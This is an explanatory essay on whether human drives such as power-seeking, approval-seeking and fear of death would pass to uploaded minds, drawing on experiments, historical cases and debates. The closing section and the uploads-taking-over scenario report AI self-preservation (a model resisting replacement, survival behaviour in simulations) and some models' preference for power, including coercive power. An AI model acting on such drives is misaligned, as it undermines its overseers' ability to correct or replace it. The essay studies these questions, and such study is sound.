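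The danger is less immediate because the signal would also affect whether the upload made the edit. If the treasurer imagined telling the conductor that she had switched off her conscience, she would probably feel ashamed and decide not to do it. A small change that she could describe as getting over excessive guilt might tempt her more.

Another commenter claimed to have gamed the signal without any editing. This person had been unhealthily selfless, and deliberately replaced the imagined person whose approval mattered to them with a fictional character. They said they then began to feel proud of acting in their own interest, and were hardly affected when people they loved died. This is one anonymous account, and its explanation for the change may be wrong. But people do change whose opinion they care about, usually by changing friends.

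A fast upload might stop caring what living people think of it without intending to. At a thousand times human speed, a friend who took an hour to answer a message would seem to take nearly six weeks. The upload would get most of its conversation from other uploads, and living people might come to seem slow and rather unimportant. Byrnes thinks approval reward weakens when a person ignores someone or sees them as unimportant or an enemy. He also suggests that approval reward explains why powerful people so often surround themselves with flatterers. The upload could go on feeling proud of its good behaviour for centuries of subjective time, while other uploads decided what counted as good.

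### Does power corrupt?

Even if an upload started with a working conscience, power might weaken it. The nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton thought that power tends to corrupt. For decades the best-known evidence for this was the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, but it is poor evidence because the organisers had told the guards a good deal about how to behave, as Thibault Le Texier showed from the experiment's archives in 2019.

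*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports a much better test, in which people had real control over other people's money. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly chose 162 of 478 Swiss business students as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about pay. Leaders with a single follower had these choices, in points:

| Option | Leader gets | Follower gets |
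|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 |
| Very antisocial (available to some leaders) | 370 | 10 |

The researchers varied power in two ways. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had all four options instead of the first three. Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of making an antisocial choice. The chance was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the fourth option, and 78 percent with both.

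The second experiment had 168 leaders, who earned about $59 on average over fifteen rounds. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader ought to do. Only 3 percent named the antisocial option, and everyone then heard this result. All the leaders began with one follower. Some, chosen at random, got two more followers after five rounds and could choose the very antisocial option after ten. Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 46.8 percent of those with low power avoided it throughout the last ten rounds, compared with 19.4 percent of those with more power. People who scored high on honesty in a personality test started out behaving better, but power affected them too.

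These are large effects, but giving leaders more power in the experiments also changed the gains and harms. The extra option tripled what a leader could gain by taking from followers. Having more followers reduced the harm to each one, because the researchers kept the total loss the same. If an antisocial choice made one follower lose 60 points, it made three followers lose only 20 each. A leader might find these smaller individual losses easier to accept even if their character hadn't changed. Still, great power outside the laboratory also tends to offer larger gains and spread the harm thinly over many people, so an upload would probably face the same temptations.

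*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) varied the same two kinds of power, how many followers leaders had and how many options, and asked leaders to reason about moral problems. Leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles, but the evidence that this made them more selfish was only suggestive. Moral reasoning did not explain the effect of having more options.

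Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring and so on matters to a person's sense of self. They studied 173 working adults and 102 students, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*. Some of the students wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and the rest wrote about an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a pool of 500 that they believed they shared with others. Taking more points improved their chance of winning $100, but if the group took too many, nobody could win.

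Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among students who had remembered feeling powerful, those with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. In the survey of working adults, assertive people were more likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer in the past week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one.

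This is hard to reconcile with the finding that honesty gave leaders no protection, though part of the explanation may be that the two traits are different. Bendahan and colleagues also point out that remembering a time when you had power is different from having it, and that people who have just written about feeling powerful may guess what the experimenter expects. Their own design is more convincing because the leaders could gain at other people's expense. But with 168 leaders, they could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

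### Results that may not hold up

Bendahan and colleagues also measured testosterone in the leaders' saliva. Power increased antisocial choices more than twice as much in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) describes a later study that linked higher testosterone to a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Findings like these might tempt engineers to try to make an upload safer by lowering its simulated testosterone.

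They would have little evidence to guide them. In September 2025 Anna Dreber and colleagues published a trial in which 1,000 men took either testosterone or a placebo through the nose and then made choices about money, risk and competition. Many earlier studies were a tenth of that size or smaller. The hormone had no detectable effect on any of the nine main measures (Stockholm School of Economics, *Testosterone doesn’t affect men’s economic decisions, large study shows*), and the men's natural levels weren't strongly connected with their choices either. Nobody in the trial had power over a group, so it didn't test whether power and testosterone act together, but it makes it harder to believe the finding that they do.

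Other research on power also calls for caution. *Power Increases Hypocrisy* (2010) reported five studies in which people who felt powerful condemned cheating more than the powerless did, but cheated more themselves. One co-author, Diederik Stapel, was later found to have invented data for many other papers, though the lead author has said that investigators cleared this one. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues tested an earlier claim that posing like a powerful person raises testosterone and makes people bolder. Their 200 participants said the poses made them feel more powerful, but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change.

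In the hypocrisy studies, the pattern reversed when people thought their power was illegitimate, and they judged themselves more strictly than they judged others. If that result is sound, an upload that thought it had won its position fairly might be less critical of itself than one that thought its power was illegitimate.

### Changed, revealed or selected

Suppose a mayor begins taking bribes in her third year. Power may have changed her, making her want or excuse things she wouldn't have before. It may have revealed that she had always been willing to take bribes but had never been offered any. Or the job may attract people who like bribes, in which case most of the other candidates would have caused similar trouble.

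Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, so differences in who becomes a leader can't explain their results. But random choice doesn't show whether power changed the leaders or revealed what they were already willing to do, because a leader who would always have taken the money looks the same as one whom power had just corrupted. Researchers could distinguish the two by taking the power away again and seeing whether the leaders went back to their earlier choices, but the 2015 experiment only increased leaders' power.

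Some of the evidence better fits the view that power reveals character. Nautilus describes an experiment in which people who felt powerful were more likely to move or unplug an annoying fan blowing on them. They presumably disliked the fan no more than anyone else, but felt freer to do something about it. The students who took fewer points after remembering power also fit this view, since power seems to have strengthened whatever they already cared about. The drop in principled reasoning that Giurge and colleagues found looks more like a change in the person, at least for a while.

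If power mostly reveals what people are already like, a programme could test candidates for uploading by giving them some real but limited power and watching what they did with it. If power changes people, a good result would be much weaker evidence, because the corruption might begin only after they had far more power than any test could offer. If selection is the main problem, who gets to apply matters most.

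*The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) measured who would pay for power over someone else when it brought them no material benefit. Each participant had $12.30 and could spend up to $2 of it on the ability to change a partner's earnings. The more they spent, the larger the change they could make, and the terms varied from round to round.

About 28 percent of the participants were benevolent, meaning that they never used the power they bought to lower their partner's earnings. Another 37 percent were inconsistent, raising the partner's earnings in some rounds and lowering them in others. Ten percent were malevolent, meaning that they never used the power they bought to raise the partner's earnings. They spent as much as the inconsistent participants. The remaining 24 percent bought power once at most. Many participants also bought more power than they used, or paid just as much to control worthless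 points, so they seem to have enjoyed power for its own sake.

Gidseg suggests that the people who hardly ever bought power might be the best ones to give it to. Those who bought it once always used it to raise their partner's pay, and by more than anyone else did. Personality questionnaires and demographic details were little help in identifying these people. They also probably wouldn't volunteer to become the first mind that can run a thousand times faster than everyone else, since they were rarely willing to spend even a few cents on power over a stranger.

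### How much can a laboratory show?

The leaders in these experiments had power for minutes or hours and could not use it to get more. Someone else set the rules and could have stopped the game. An upload in control of the world would have nobody to stop it, and it could make its position permanent. The stakes also differ so much that extrapolating from the experiments could overstate or understate the danger. It could overstate it because plenty of people who would take a few dollars from a stranger would never kill one. It could understate it because many people who would never take a few dollars have never had an offer large enough to make them consider it.

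Historical cases involve larger stakes, though they lack random assignment. Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. At home a constitution and a parliament limited him, and his reign was fairly ordinary. From 1885 he also personally ruled the Congo, where almost nothing limited him, and his agents ran a system of forced labour under which huge numbers of people died, by some estimates millions. The same man behaved very differently in the two places during the same period, roughly as we would expect if opportunity and the threat of punishment explain such behaviour. But King Jigme Singye Wangchuck of Bhutan voluntarily gave up most of his power and pressed his rather reluctant subjects to accept elections.

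The two kings also differed in how they saw the people they ruled. Leopold never visited the Congo and had no reason to think of himself as Congolese. According to *Highly identified power-holders feel responsible*, whether people with power feel responsible for a group depends partly on whether they identify with it. An upload would remember being human and would very likely think of itself as human at first, but it might not after a few thousand subjective years among other uploads.

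### A billion copies of one American

One participant in an online discussion of AI risk described a scenario that combines most of these problems. Somebody uploads a randomly chosen modern American, runs the upload at a thousand times human speed, makes a billion copies and puts them to work throughout the economy. Automatic training makes them more capable every week. After a few years they are effectively running the world, and they realize they could take it over completely and remake it as they liked.

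The participant quickly guessed how likely they would be to do so, and how likely the result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. For comparison, the participant answered the same questions about three other kinds of mind.

| Who runs the world | Chance of seizing power | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A random modern American | 90% | 15% |
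| A random person from the past 10,000 years | 96% | 25% |
| An intelligent octopus from another Earth | 98% | 75% |
| An artificial neural network | 98% | 95% |

These numbers are the participant's gut feelings, based on conquests, purges and how humans treat animals. If these guesses are right, a mind's values have little effect on whether it takes power but a large effect on what it does afterwards. They also imply that most Americans who took over the world would run it well enough for humanity to survive.

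Others in the discussion thought this overstated how much humans want power. One agreed that people sometimes take things when they won't be caught, but pointed out that they also pass up many such chances, and so thought it a mistake to be confident that humans are very power-seeking. The traffic light results partly support this reply. But none of the people who passed up those chances had anything like the power of the billion copies, which together would do a trillion years of thinking every calendar year, about 120 times as much as everyone now alive. Another participant argued that humans have stayed fairly safe from one another because their abilities are so similar, and expected much smaller gaps in ability than this to end badly.

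One reply was that the copies are slaves. Anyone forced to work without end would take over if that were the only way to stop, so a takeover would be very weak evidence of how much they like power. This objection seems right, and it makes the 90 percent figure much less informative about free uploads with wages and legal rights. The same person added that the weekly training might make the copies enjoy their work, in which case they would probably not rebel. That could keep everyone safe, but only by changing what the copies wanted.

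Participants also disagreed about what the copies would do with ordinary humans. One thought the copies would almost certainly leave them alone, because sparing an existing civilisation would take a tiny share of the resources available in space. Wiping it out would be like exterminating all the wildlife on Earth to gain a penny. The thought experiment's author answered that people could spare farm animals a great deal of suffering for little money and mostly don't. Both comparisons seem fair. People pay to protect some animals while eating others, which suggests that humans could secure survival more easily than good treatment.

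The discussion paid less attention to the copies all coming from one person. Suppose each copy had only a one-in-a-million chance of attempting a takeover in a year of its own time. If the copies together lived a trillion such years in each calendar year, they would make about a million attempts. The other copies might well prevent them. But the copies would share a character and, to begin with, a set of memories, so an argument that persuaded one of them would probably persuade many. Byrnes estimates that about 99 percent of Americans care about norms, and in his picture of society they keep the other 1 percent under control. If he is right, there is about a 99 percent chance that copies of a randomly chosen American would all start out caring about norms, and a 1 percent chance that none of them would.

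## How would copying, editing and competition change inherited drives?

Copies of one person start with the same motives but may not keep them. Even if an upload begins with every urge and goal the original person had, saving backups, altering its own software and competing with other uploads for computing power could each change what uploads want. The effect of competition is the easiest to overlook because it can change what most uploads want without changing any individual upload's motives.

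### What does a backup protect?

Bostrom argues that a software mind has more reason to protect its goals than to protect any one running copy of itself. If he is right, a backup would protect most of what the historian needs to finish her book on the Danube. He adds that software minds might swap memories and skills so freely that it would make more sense to track goals than separate persons.

Backups also give an upload something new to guard. Suppose the historian keeps files at three sites. Each site has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its file and the same chance of having it copied by a thief. If these events are independent, the chance of losing all three files in a year is one in a million, but the chance of at least one theft is about 3 percent. Theft might be worse than destruction. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines pirates turning one stolen copy into millions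 of tortured slaves. He suggests that uploads might prefer physical bodies with skulls that self-destruct if somebody breaks in, which is a sensible precaution for someone with a backup elsewhere.

An upload's loss when a running copy ends depends on what it counts as survival. Suppose a fire destroys the historian's computer, and engineers restart her from a file saved 24 hours before the fire.

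| What she thinks matters | Her loss with a day-old backup | Her loss with a ten-year-old backup |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the book written | A day's work | Up to ten years' work |
| Her memories and character carrying on | A day of memories | Much of the person she had become |
| This particular run of the software carrying on | Her life | Her life |

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that what matters is the continuation of memory and character, not identity as such. In his best-known example, a teletransporter destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, cites a 2009 survey in which slightly more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. When David Bourget and David Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020,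 about 35 percent chose survival and 40 percent death. They also asked about uploading, for which about 27 percent chose survival and 54 percent death.

A backup is a harder case than the teletransporter because the restored historian never lived through the day of the fire, while the teletransporter's copy remembers everything up to the last second. Nobody continues the life of the woman who did live through that day. But as Shulman points out, people who care mainly about psychological similarity might find this no worse than waking up with no memory of a night of drinking. People who think only a continuous physical process counts as survival would presumably regard the original brain scan as death, and few would volunteer unless they were already dying. The first uploads would therefore probably include unusually many people who find backups reassuring.

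A backup also goes out of date sooner for a faster mind. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would lose nearly three years of experience if it were restored from yesterday's backup. But it could save backups more often. In *The Age of Em*, a book about what an economy of uploads would be like, Hanson (2016) estimates that uploads could afford to save one at least every five minutes of subjective time.

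### Would the fear go away?

An upload might still be terrified of ending, even if it were convinced that a backup made this harmless. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that uploading would change the fear of death but not abolish it. Backups make death a matter of degree, since a worse accident means restoring an older file and losing more memories. An upload would also see fewer reminders of death, with no ageing body and perhaps no dying friends. But no hardware can guarantee that a file will last forever. A war or a computer virus could bring the fear back even if the danger were tiny, much as terrorism frightens people who are very unlikely to encounter it.

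Linssen and Lemmens also expect uploads to get used to whatever level of safety they have and then demand more. They quote the anthropologist Ernest Becker, who thought that an accident would seem ten times as absurd, and so ten times as threatening, if it took 900 years of life from someone instead of 90. This is speculation about minds nobody has observed, but a safer life would plausibly give an upload more to lose.

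People can apparently become attached to a record of themselves quickly. In a virtual reality study that Linssen and Lemmens describe, participants believed that a university would store their digital likenesses for future generations. When they learned that it wouldn't, they were so angry that the researchers stopped the study. Some of that anger may have been about the deception.

An upload's quick alarm reactions and its slower dread would probably have different triggers. People who steer a robot through a camera soon feel as if they are where the robot is, and threatening to drop it off a cliff produces the same bodily reactions as a threat to themselves. An upload might therefore panic when its simulated body fell off a simulated cliff, which couldn't hurt it, and feel nothing while a technician deleted its files, because none of its senses would detect the deletion. Dread depends on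 what a person believes, so an upload could still dread losing its files. Linssen and Lemmens expect uploads to worry less about particular machines and more about losing their data, and to spend money on protecting it. An inherited fear of death could also lead uploads to seek encryption, spare sites, political influence and control over whoever runs the machines, since anyone with access could erase or alter them.

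### Copies that last an afternoon

Hanson thinks most uploads would come to accept being temporary. In *The Age of Em*, short-lived copies called "spurs" do most of the work. An upload splits off a spur at the start of the working day, and the spur ends or retires by the end of the day. Many tasks take about an hour. Using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three, partly because a spur that has ended needs no rest or leisure, though the upload loses the chance to learn from the work. Hanson expects uploads to see the end of a spur as choosing not to remember a part of themselves, not as a death.

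In a talk, *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares the end of a short-lived copy to being at a party you know you won't remember the next day. You could think that you are about to die, or just that you won't remember the party. Hanson expects short-lived copies to take the calmer attitude because it helps them get along. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, quotes him as writing that "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well". Hanson distinguishes between erasing one of many copies and erasing the last one, so an upload that made short-lived copies every morning might still defend its archive fiercely.

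Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, raised several objections. One thought the party comparison hid the important difference, since a forgetful partygoer still has the same brain the next day. Another argued that a copy clever enough to do difficult work could also think about its own life, and saw no reason why the copy would choose to end. A milder version of Hanson's party already happens in hospitals, where patients given the sedative midazolam often forget conversations they had while awake. Few of them seem to mind, but unlike a spur, they are still alive the next day.

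An upload expects to gain when it agrees to make a spur, but hours later the spur has to face its own end with the same brainstem and imagination as the person who agreed. Many people's first spurs would probably beg for more time, and some might try to escape. But uploads whose spurs caused trouble would get less work and have less money for copies, while uploads whose spurs ended quietly would become common. Hanson's account is therefore more convincing as a prediction about uploads after years of competition than about how an ordinary person's first spur would feel.

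One of the blog's readers suggested that competition might favour a willingness to die rather than a new idea of what death is. Honeybees, for example, die to defend the hive. This difference would matter for predicting a spur's behaviour. A spur that thought it was only going to forget something might be calm about every deletion, but one willing to die for a purpose might resist if it stopped believing in that purpose.

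### Editing a brain nobody understands

Copying doesn't change an upload's motives, but editing might. Many uploads and their employers would want greater intelligence because it would help with almost any goal. Engineers who had copied a brain part by part could change any number in the software without knowing what else the change would affect.

Evolution fitted each part of the brain to work with the others as they are. Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which a piece of chromosome 7 is missing, may show what can happen when the brain's proportions change. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable and lack the usual fear of unfamiliar adults. The rear parts of their cortex are smaller than usual, while the frontal lobes are roughly normal. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that frontal signals, including certain social emotions, therefore have too much influence.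 If he is right, an engineer who enlarged an upload's frontal cortex to improve its planning might also make it too trusting of strangers. The explanation is uncertain, though, because the missing piece contains more than twenty genes, and some of them may affect sociability directly.

Brains tolerate some kinds of damage well. They lose neurons without obvious harm, and people often recover abilities lost to a stroke. But evolution could only make the brain robust against problems that people's ancestors had, and none of them had their frontal cortex artificially enlarged. A fairly slight chemical imbalance seems enough to cause psychosis.

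Unlike sudden madness, a small change in what someone cares about might not be easy to notice. One member of an online forum reported that the antidepressant Lexapro improved their mood and energy but also drew them into pointless arguments, and thought that a less introspective person would have missed this. Even if each edit had a 98 percent chance of leaving an upload's final goals unchanged, the chance that fifty edits would all do so is only about 36 percent. An upload that compared itself only with its previous version might approve every edit and still end up with goals it would never have agreed to at the start.

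Speeding up the whole emulation evenly should be much safer than changing the balance between its parts, although it would still alter the upload's relationship with slower people. Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to make only a few useful tweaks, because brains will remain poorly understood. In his scenario, uploads therefore have fairly ordinary human personalities, and the main changes come from choosing whom to copy.

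### Breeding a cleverer upload

Another forum participant described how an upload might use selective breeding to enhance itself without understanding its own brain. It would make thousands of copies of itself, alter each one at random, test them on difficult problems, keep the best and repeat the process. Most of the changes would do harm, but a few might help, and nobody would need to know why. However, a test of problem-solving wouldn't show what else had changed in the copies that were kept.

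Selecting for ability could greatly change motivation even if the two are only weakly connected. Suppose ambition has a correlation of 0.2 with test scores among the altered copies, perhaps because ambitious copies try harder. The top 1 percent would score about 2.7 standard deviations above average on the test, so they would be about half a standard deviation above average in ambition. Exact copies would keep all of that increase, whereas children of exceptional parents tend to be closer to the average than their parents are. If each round of selection produced as much new variation as the one before, ten rounds would raise ambition by more than five standard deviations, which is further from the average than almost anyone alive is on any trait.

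The forum participant suggested leaving long gaps between rounds so that the improved copies could look for ways to prevent further value drift. Another possibility was to stop after a modest improvement and let the slightly cleverer uploads work on safer methods. Both plans require patience from everyone who has the technology. But the people most likely to try breeding uploads might be the least likely to do it carefully. Early uploading would probably be dangerous, so it would attract people who like risks, and only someone who could stand creating large numbers of broken copies of themselves would try breeding at all.

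### Would an upload guard its goals?

An upload that wanted to protect its goals could test each edit on a copy first and keep an unedited version of itself to judge the results. This would probably prevent crude mistakes, such as an enhancement that made a devoted father indifferent to his daughter.

But an upload can protect only the goals it knows about. Bostrom suggests that people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. The man with nine bakeries knows he wants a tenth, but he may not know how much of that desire depends on his rivalry with his brother-in-law. He might therefore agree to an edit that removed the rivalry and be surprised to lose interest in the tenth bakery.

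Bostrom also lists reasons an agent might change its final goals on purpose. If nobody will make a deal with an upload they can't trust, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others inspect the result. It might want to become more compassionate, or change to please someone else. It might also delete a goal to save computing resources if the goal took up a lot of space and was rarely relevant. For example, an upload that never expected to meet another animal could delete its concern for animals. These changes need not be value drift, since the upload chooses them, but they might still worry people who had relied on its old goals.

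Competition would make it harder for uploads to be cautious about changes to their minds. Shulman points out that if a risky alteration makes uploads more productive, everyone may have to adopt it or go out of business. An upload might reasonably accept a 2 percent chance of corrupting its values if it would otherwise almost certainly run out of money. Human minds may not guard their goals strongly anyway, if Byrnes is right that people mostly approve of the desires that would impress their friends. A wish to keep one's goals therefore protects better against one large, obvious edit than against many small, profitable ones.

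### From 1 percent to 73 percent

Competition could change what most uploads want even if none of them ever edited anything. Suppose there are a million uploads, and 10,000 of them belong to an acquisitive line, meaning copies that descend from one acquisitive person. They put nearly everything they earn into computing for more copies, so their numbers grow by 10 percent a month. Everyone else grows by 5 percent. After *n* months, the ratio of the acquisitive line to the rest is

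(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Years | Acquisitive line | Everyone else | Acquisitive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| 5 | 3 million | 18 million | 14% |
| 10 | 930 million | 350 million | 73% |
| 15 | 280 billion | 6.5 billion | 98% |

The line becomes a majority after a little more than eight years. No upload in the example has become greedier, and the moderate ones could still have exactly the values they started with. Surveying the same individuals over time would show no change in their values, even though an election would give a very different result from one held ten years earlier.

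Even if a shortage of computing kept the total number of uploads fixed, the acquisitive line could outbid the others for machines, and its share would rise just as fast while the others shrank. Limits on copying would stop its share from rising if they held every line to the same growth rate. If they took effect after two years, they would freeze that share at 3 percent. The line's growth might also slow without limits, because copies of one person have the same skills and would drive down one another's wages.

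Unreliable inheritance would help too. If 5 percent of the acquisitive copies lost the trait each month, the line would grow by only 4.5 percent a month, and its share would slowly fall. Value drift might protect the population from selection this way, though it could just as easily produce worse values. The moderate uploads might also imitate the successful ones, in which case the acquisitive line would stop outgrowing them but its habits would still spread.

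The monthly growth rates are invented, but selection among uploads would probably be fast. Hanson notes that the last few centuries contain only about a dozen human generations, too few for evolution to have adjusted people's values to modern life. A copied upload could start work immediately, without the roughly twenty years of care a child needs first.

### What would competition reward?

An upload that wants to be rich might not want to make copies, because it would have to share its fortune with each copy or send the copies out with nothing. A willingness to turn resources into more copies spreads fastest, and this is quite different from a desire for luxuries.

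Hanson illustrates this with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because she thinks the copy would have a life worth living. If lawyers earn more than the copy would need, she may even agree to let it start life in debt for its hardware. She keeps agreeing until wages fall to the lowest level at which she thinks a copy's life would be worthwhile. If another lawyer would accept less, that lawyer's copies take over instead. Many human lawyers lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession. The person copied most is someone who can live on very little and still be glad to exist, so Hanson expects most uploads eventually to value life even when it is hard or short.

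In the scenario of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, uploads would keep their ambition but direct it mostly at work. Competition pushes nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an upload, and most of the income goes to copies of about a thousand exceptionally able people. These copies tend to be conscientious, agreeable and calm, and to be workaholics, perhaps working twelve hours of each subjective day. Hanson also thinks they would promote themselves, flatter their bosses and ask directly for what they want, as people who get and keep power do today.

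These uploads would still have inherited the wishes of people who were used to comfort. According to Hanson, their poverty wouldn't involve hunger, pain or sickness, and it would hurt their pride less because nearly everyone around them would be poor too. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson greatly overstates how good their lives would be. He also doubts that knowing most humans in history lived at subsistence level would help, since middle-class American parents who heard this about their own child's future would feel worse. Caplan seems right about the first uploads, who would remember better wages, but he may be wrong about later ones, most of whom would descend from the people who minded poverty least.

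Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to be useful in at least 30 percent of possible futures if his main assumptions hold, and in at least 10 percent overall. One of these assumptions is that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. Progress in AI since 2016 has made this look very doubtful. If AI systems could do legal work more cheaply than any upload, there would be little demand for a million uploaded lawyers. Uploads would then multiply mainly because they owned computers or because somebody wanted them to exist, so wanting to own computers would matter more than liking hard work.

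### Groups that outlive their members

Randal Koene, who suggested that uploads might rewrite their own rewards and become passive, has also explained why such minds might be rare. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) argues that in a world of constant competition, a mind most needs a consistent system of rewards aimed at survival. An upload that had made itself perfectly content would stop earning and, unless it had savings, would soon be unable to pay for the computer it runs on. This seems right about lines of uploads, but it needn't be true of each member. A line could keep gathering resources even if some members sacrificed themselves for it, much as a strong honeybee colony can hold tens of kilograms of honey although a worker usually dies when she stings a mammal.

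Shulman thinks uploads could form "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a copy of its best worker at her most alert, start a fresh copy from that file for each short job, and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try a thousand ways of teaching the same person, keep the best-taught copy and delete the rest. Uploads that cared about their own survival would try to avoid this. If wages were close to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let a self-sacrificing group outbid them.

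Members could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might agree with Parfit that having a similar copy live on is nearly as good as surviving. Others might see deletion as dying for a cause, like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her commitments. Shulman adds that even an upload that cared only about its own future copies would want those copies to care about one another, because quarrels among them would waste its resources.

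Frequent deletion would also limit value drift. Every copy from the same file starts with the same loyalties, so the group could test some copies thoroughly before trusting the rest. If the group replaced each copy with a fresh one after a short time, each would have little time to change its mind. This might keep a billion police officers honest, but it would work just as well for keeping them loyal to a tyrant, because a copy that began to have moral doubts would soon be deleted.

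Shulman's example from war shows how much an individual's wish to survive can differ from the group's. In the example, a country could destroy its rival with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of its own inhabitants. People who care about their own lives would have a strong reason not to attack, since each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism could treat the losses as an unusually large round of deletions and replace the lost members using hardware bought with the spoils. Competition could thus produce uploads that hardly fear death individually, in groups that take and hold more than individuals afraid of death would dare to. Threats against single copies would do little to restrain such groups.

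In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that this exaggerates how easily large groups can share values and how much they gain from it. In nature and in business, loyalty tends to be strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones. Copies that specialise in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge them back into one mind. A group that allowed only brief copies of a single upload would therefore innovate less. Hanson also thinks that property rights and contracts could provide most of the same gains. An upload could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for itself.

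Hanson's objections are a good reason to doubt that one group would take over the world. They matter less for the urge to survive, because his contracts also favour uploads that peacefully accept an agreed end. In both his account and Shulman's, uploads that refuse to let any copy end do badly. Hanson thinks his contracts would require less selection than Shulman's groups, since accepting a contract takes less devotion than loving a superorganism.

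### What might competition strip away?

The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a virus's genetic material, a strand of RNA, into a solution that supplied everything it needed for copying. He then repeatedly moved some of the resulting strands to a fresh solution. *Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala, 2012) reports that the strands that copied themselves fastest took over, and that anything they didn't need for copying slowed them down. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220.

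In a 2004 essay, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom worried that uncontrolled competition could strip digital minds of traits such as humour, play and affection. These traits may once have helped people's ancestors to survive and reproduce, but they might only slow down an upload that lives by selling its labour. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of his later book, adds that digital minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they hardly remained separate individuals. They might even stop being conscious, if consciousness didn't help them earn money.

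Brains would be harder to strip down than Spiegelman's RNA. An RNA strand can lose a piece and keep copying, but the parts of a brain depend on one another. An upload without affection might also be a poor colleague or negotiator. The interdependence that makes enhancement risky would therefore slow the removal of parts too, though it would offer less protection once somebody understood which parts an upload could do without.

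Bostrom thought that ending such competition might take a singleton, his term for a single authority with control over the whole world. Shulman expects that superorganisms could form one more easily than ordinary people, because copies with the same fixed loyalties could staff its police and enforce its treaties. But they would first have gone through years of competition, and their singleton might preserve whatever values they had by then.

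## Do AI systems trained on human writing show human drives?

Nobody can test an upload's motives yet, but software whose behaviour comes largely from people already exists. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by rewarding answers that people like or that solve a problem correctly. None of this copies a brain, so if human motives turned up in a language model anyway, that would suggest they can pass into software by a much cruder method than uploading.

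### Three possible sources

Suppose a model drafts reports for an office and objects when the manager announces that a newer model will replace it. It might be imitating people, who usually object when someone threatens their job. Its reasoning might be that it can't finish the reports if it is replaced, which would make staying in use an instrumental goal, as it is for the historian. Or its later training may have rewarded persistence so often that it now persists even when nobody wants it to.

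Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model first learns to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If so, the assistant could inherit human habits. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes models placed in a simulated world with energy sources but not told to survive. All of them behaved in ways that favoured survival, though some gave up resources to help their group. The paper attributes this to the survival reasoning found throughout human writing. But any competent planner would look for energy in such a world, so the result fits equally well with models seeking energy as a means to some other goal.

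AI systems' talk of survival is easier to trace to human writing. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts produced more self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and that tightly constrained prompts suppressed it in most. This differs from a person's fear of death, which doesn't normally depend on the length of a question.

### Measuring a preference for power

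In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to find out what models prefer. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them by answering A or B. Because the answers varied, they repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), chosen so that the chance of a model picking *x* over *y* came as close as possible to

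Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick the better outcome about 84 percent of the time. Larger models fitted this formula better and contradicted themselves less.

The team tested for an interest in power by scoring how much personal power each outcome would give an AI, separating coercive power, which relies on physical force, from non-coercive power. They correlated these scores with the models' utilities. Models of all sizes moderately favoured non-coercive power. Larger models tended to strongly oppose coercive power, though a few capable ones still favoured it.

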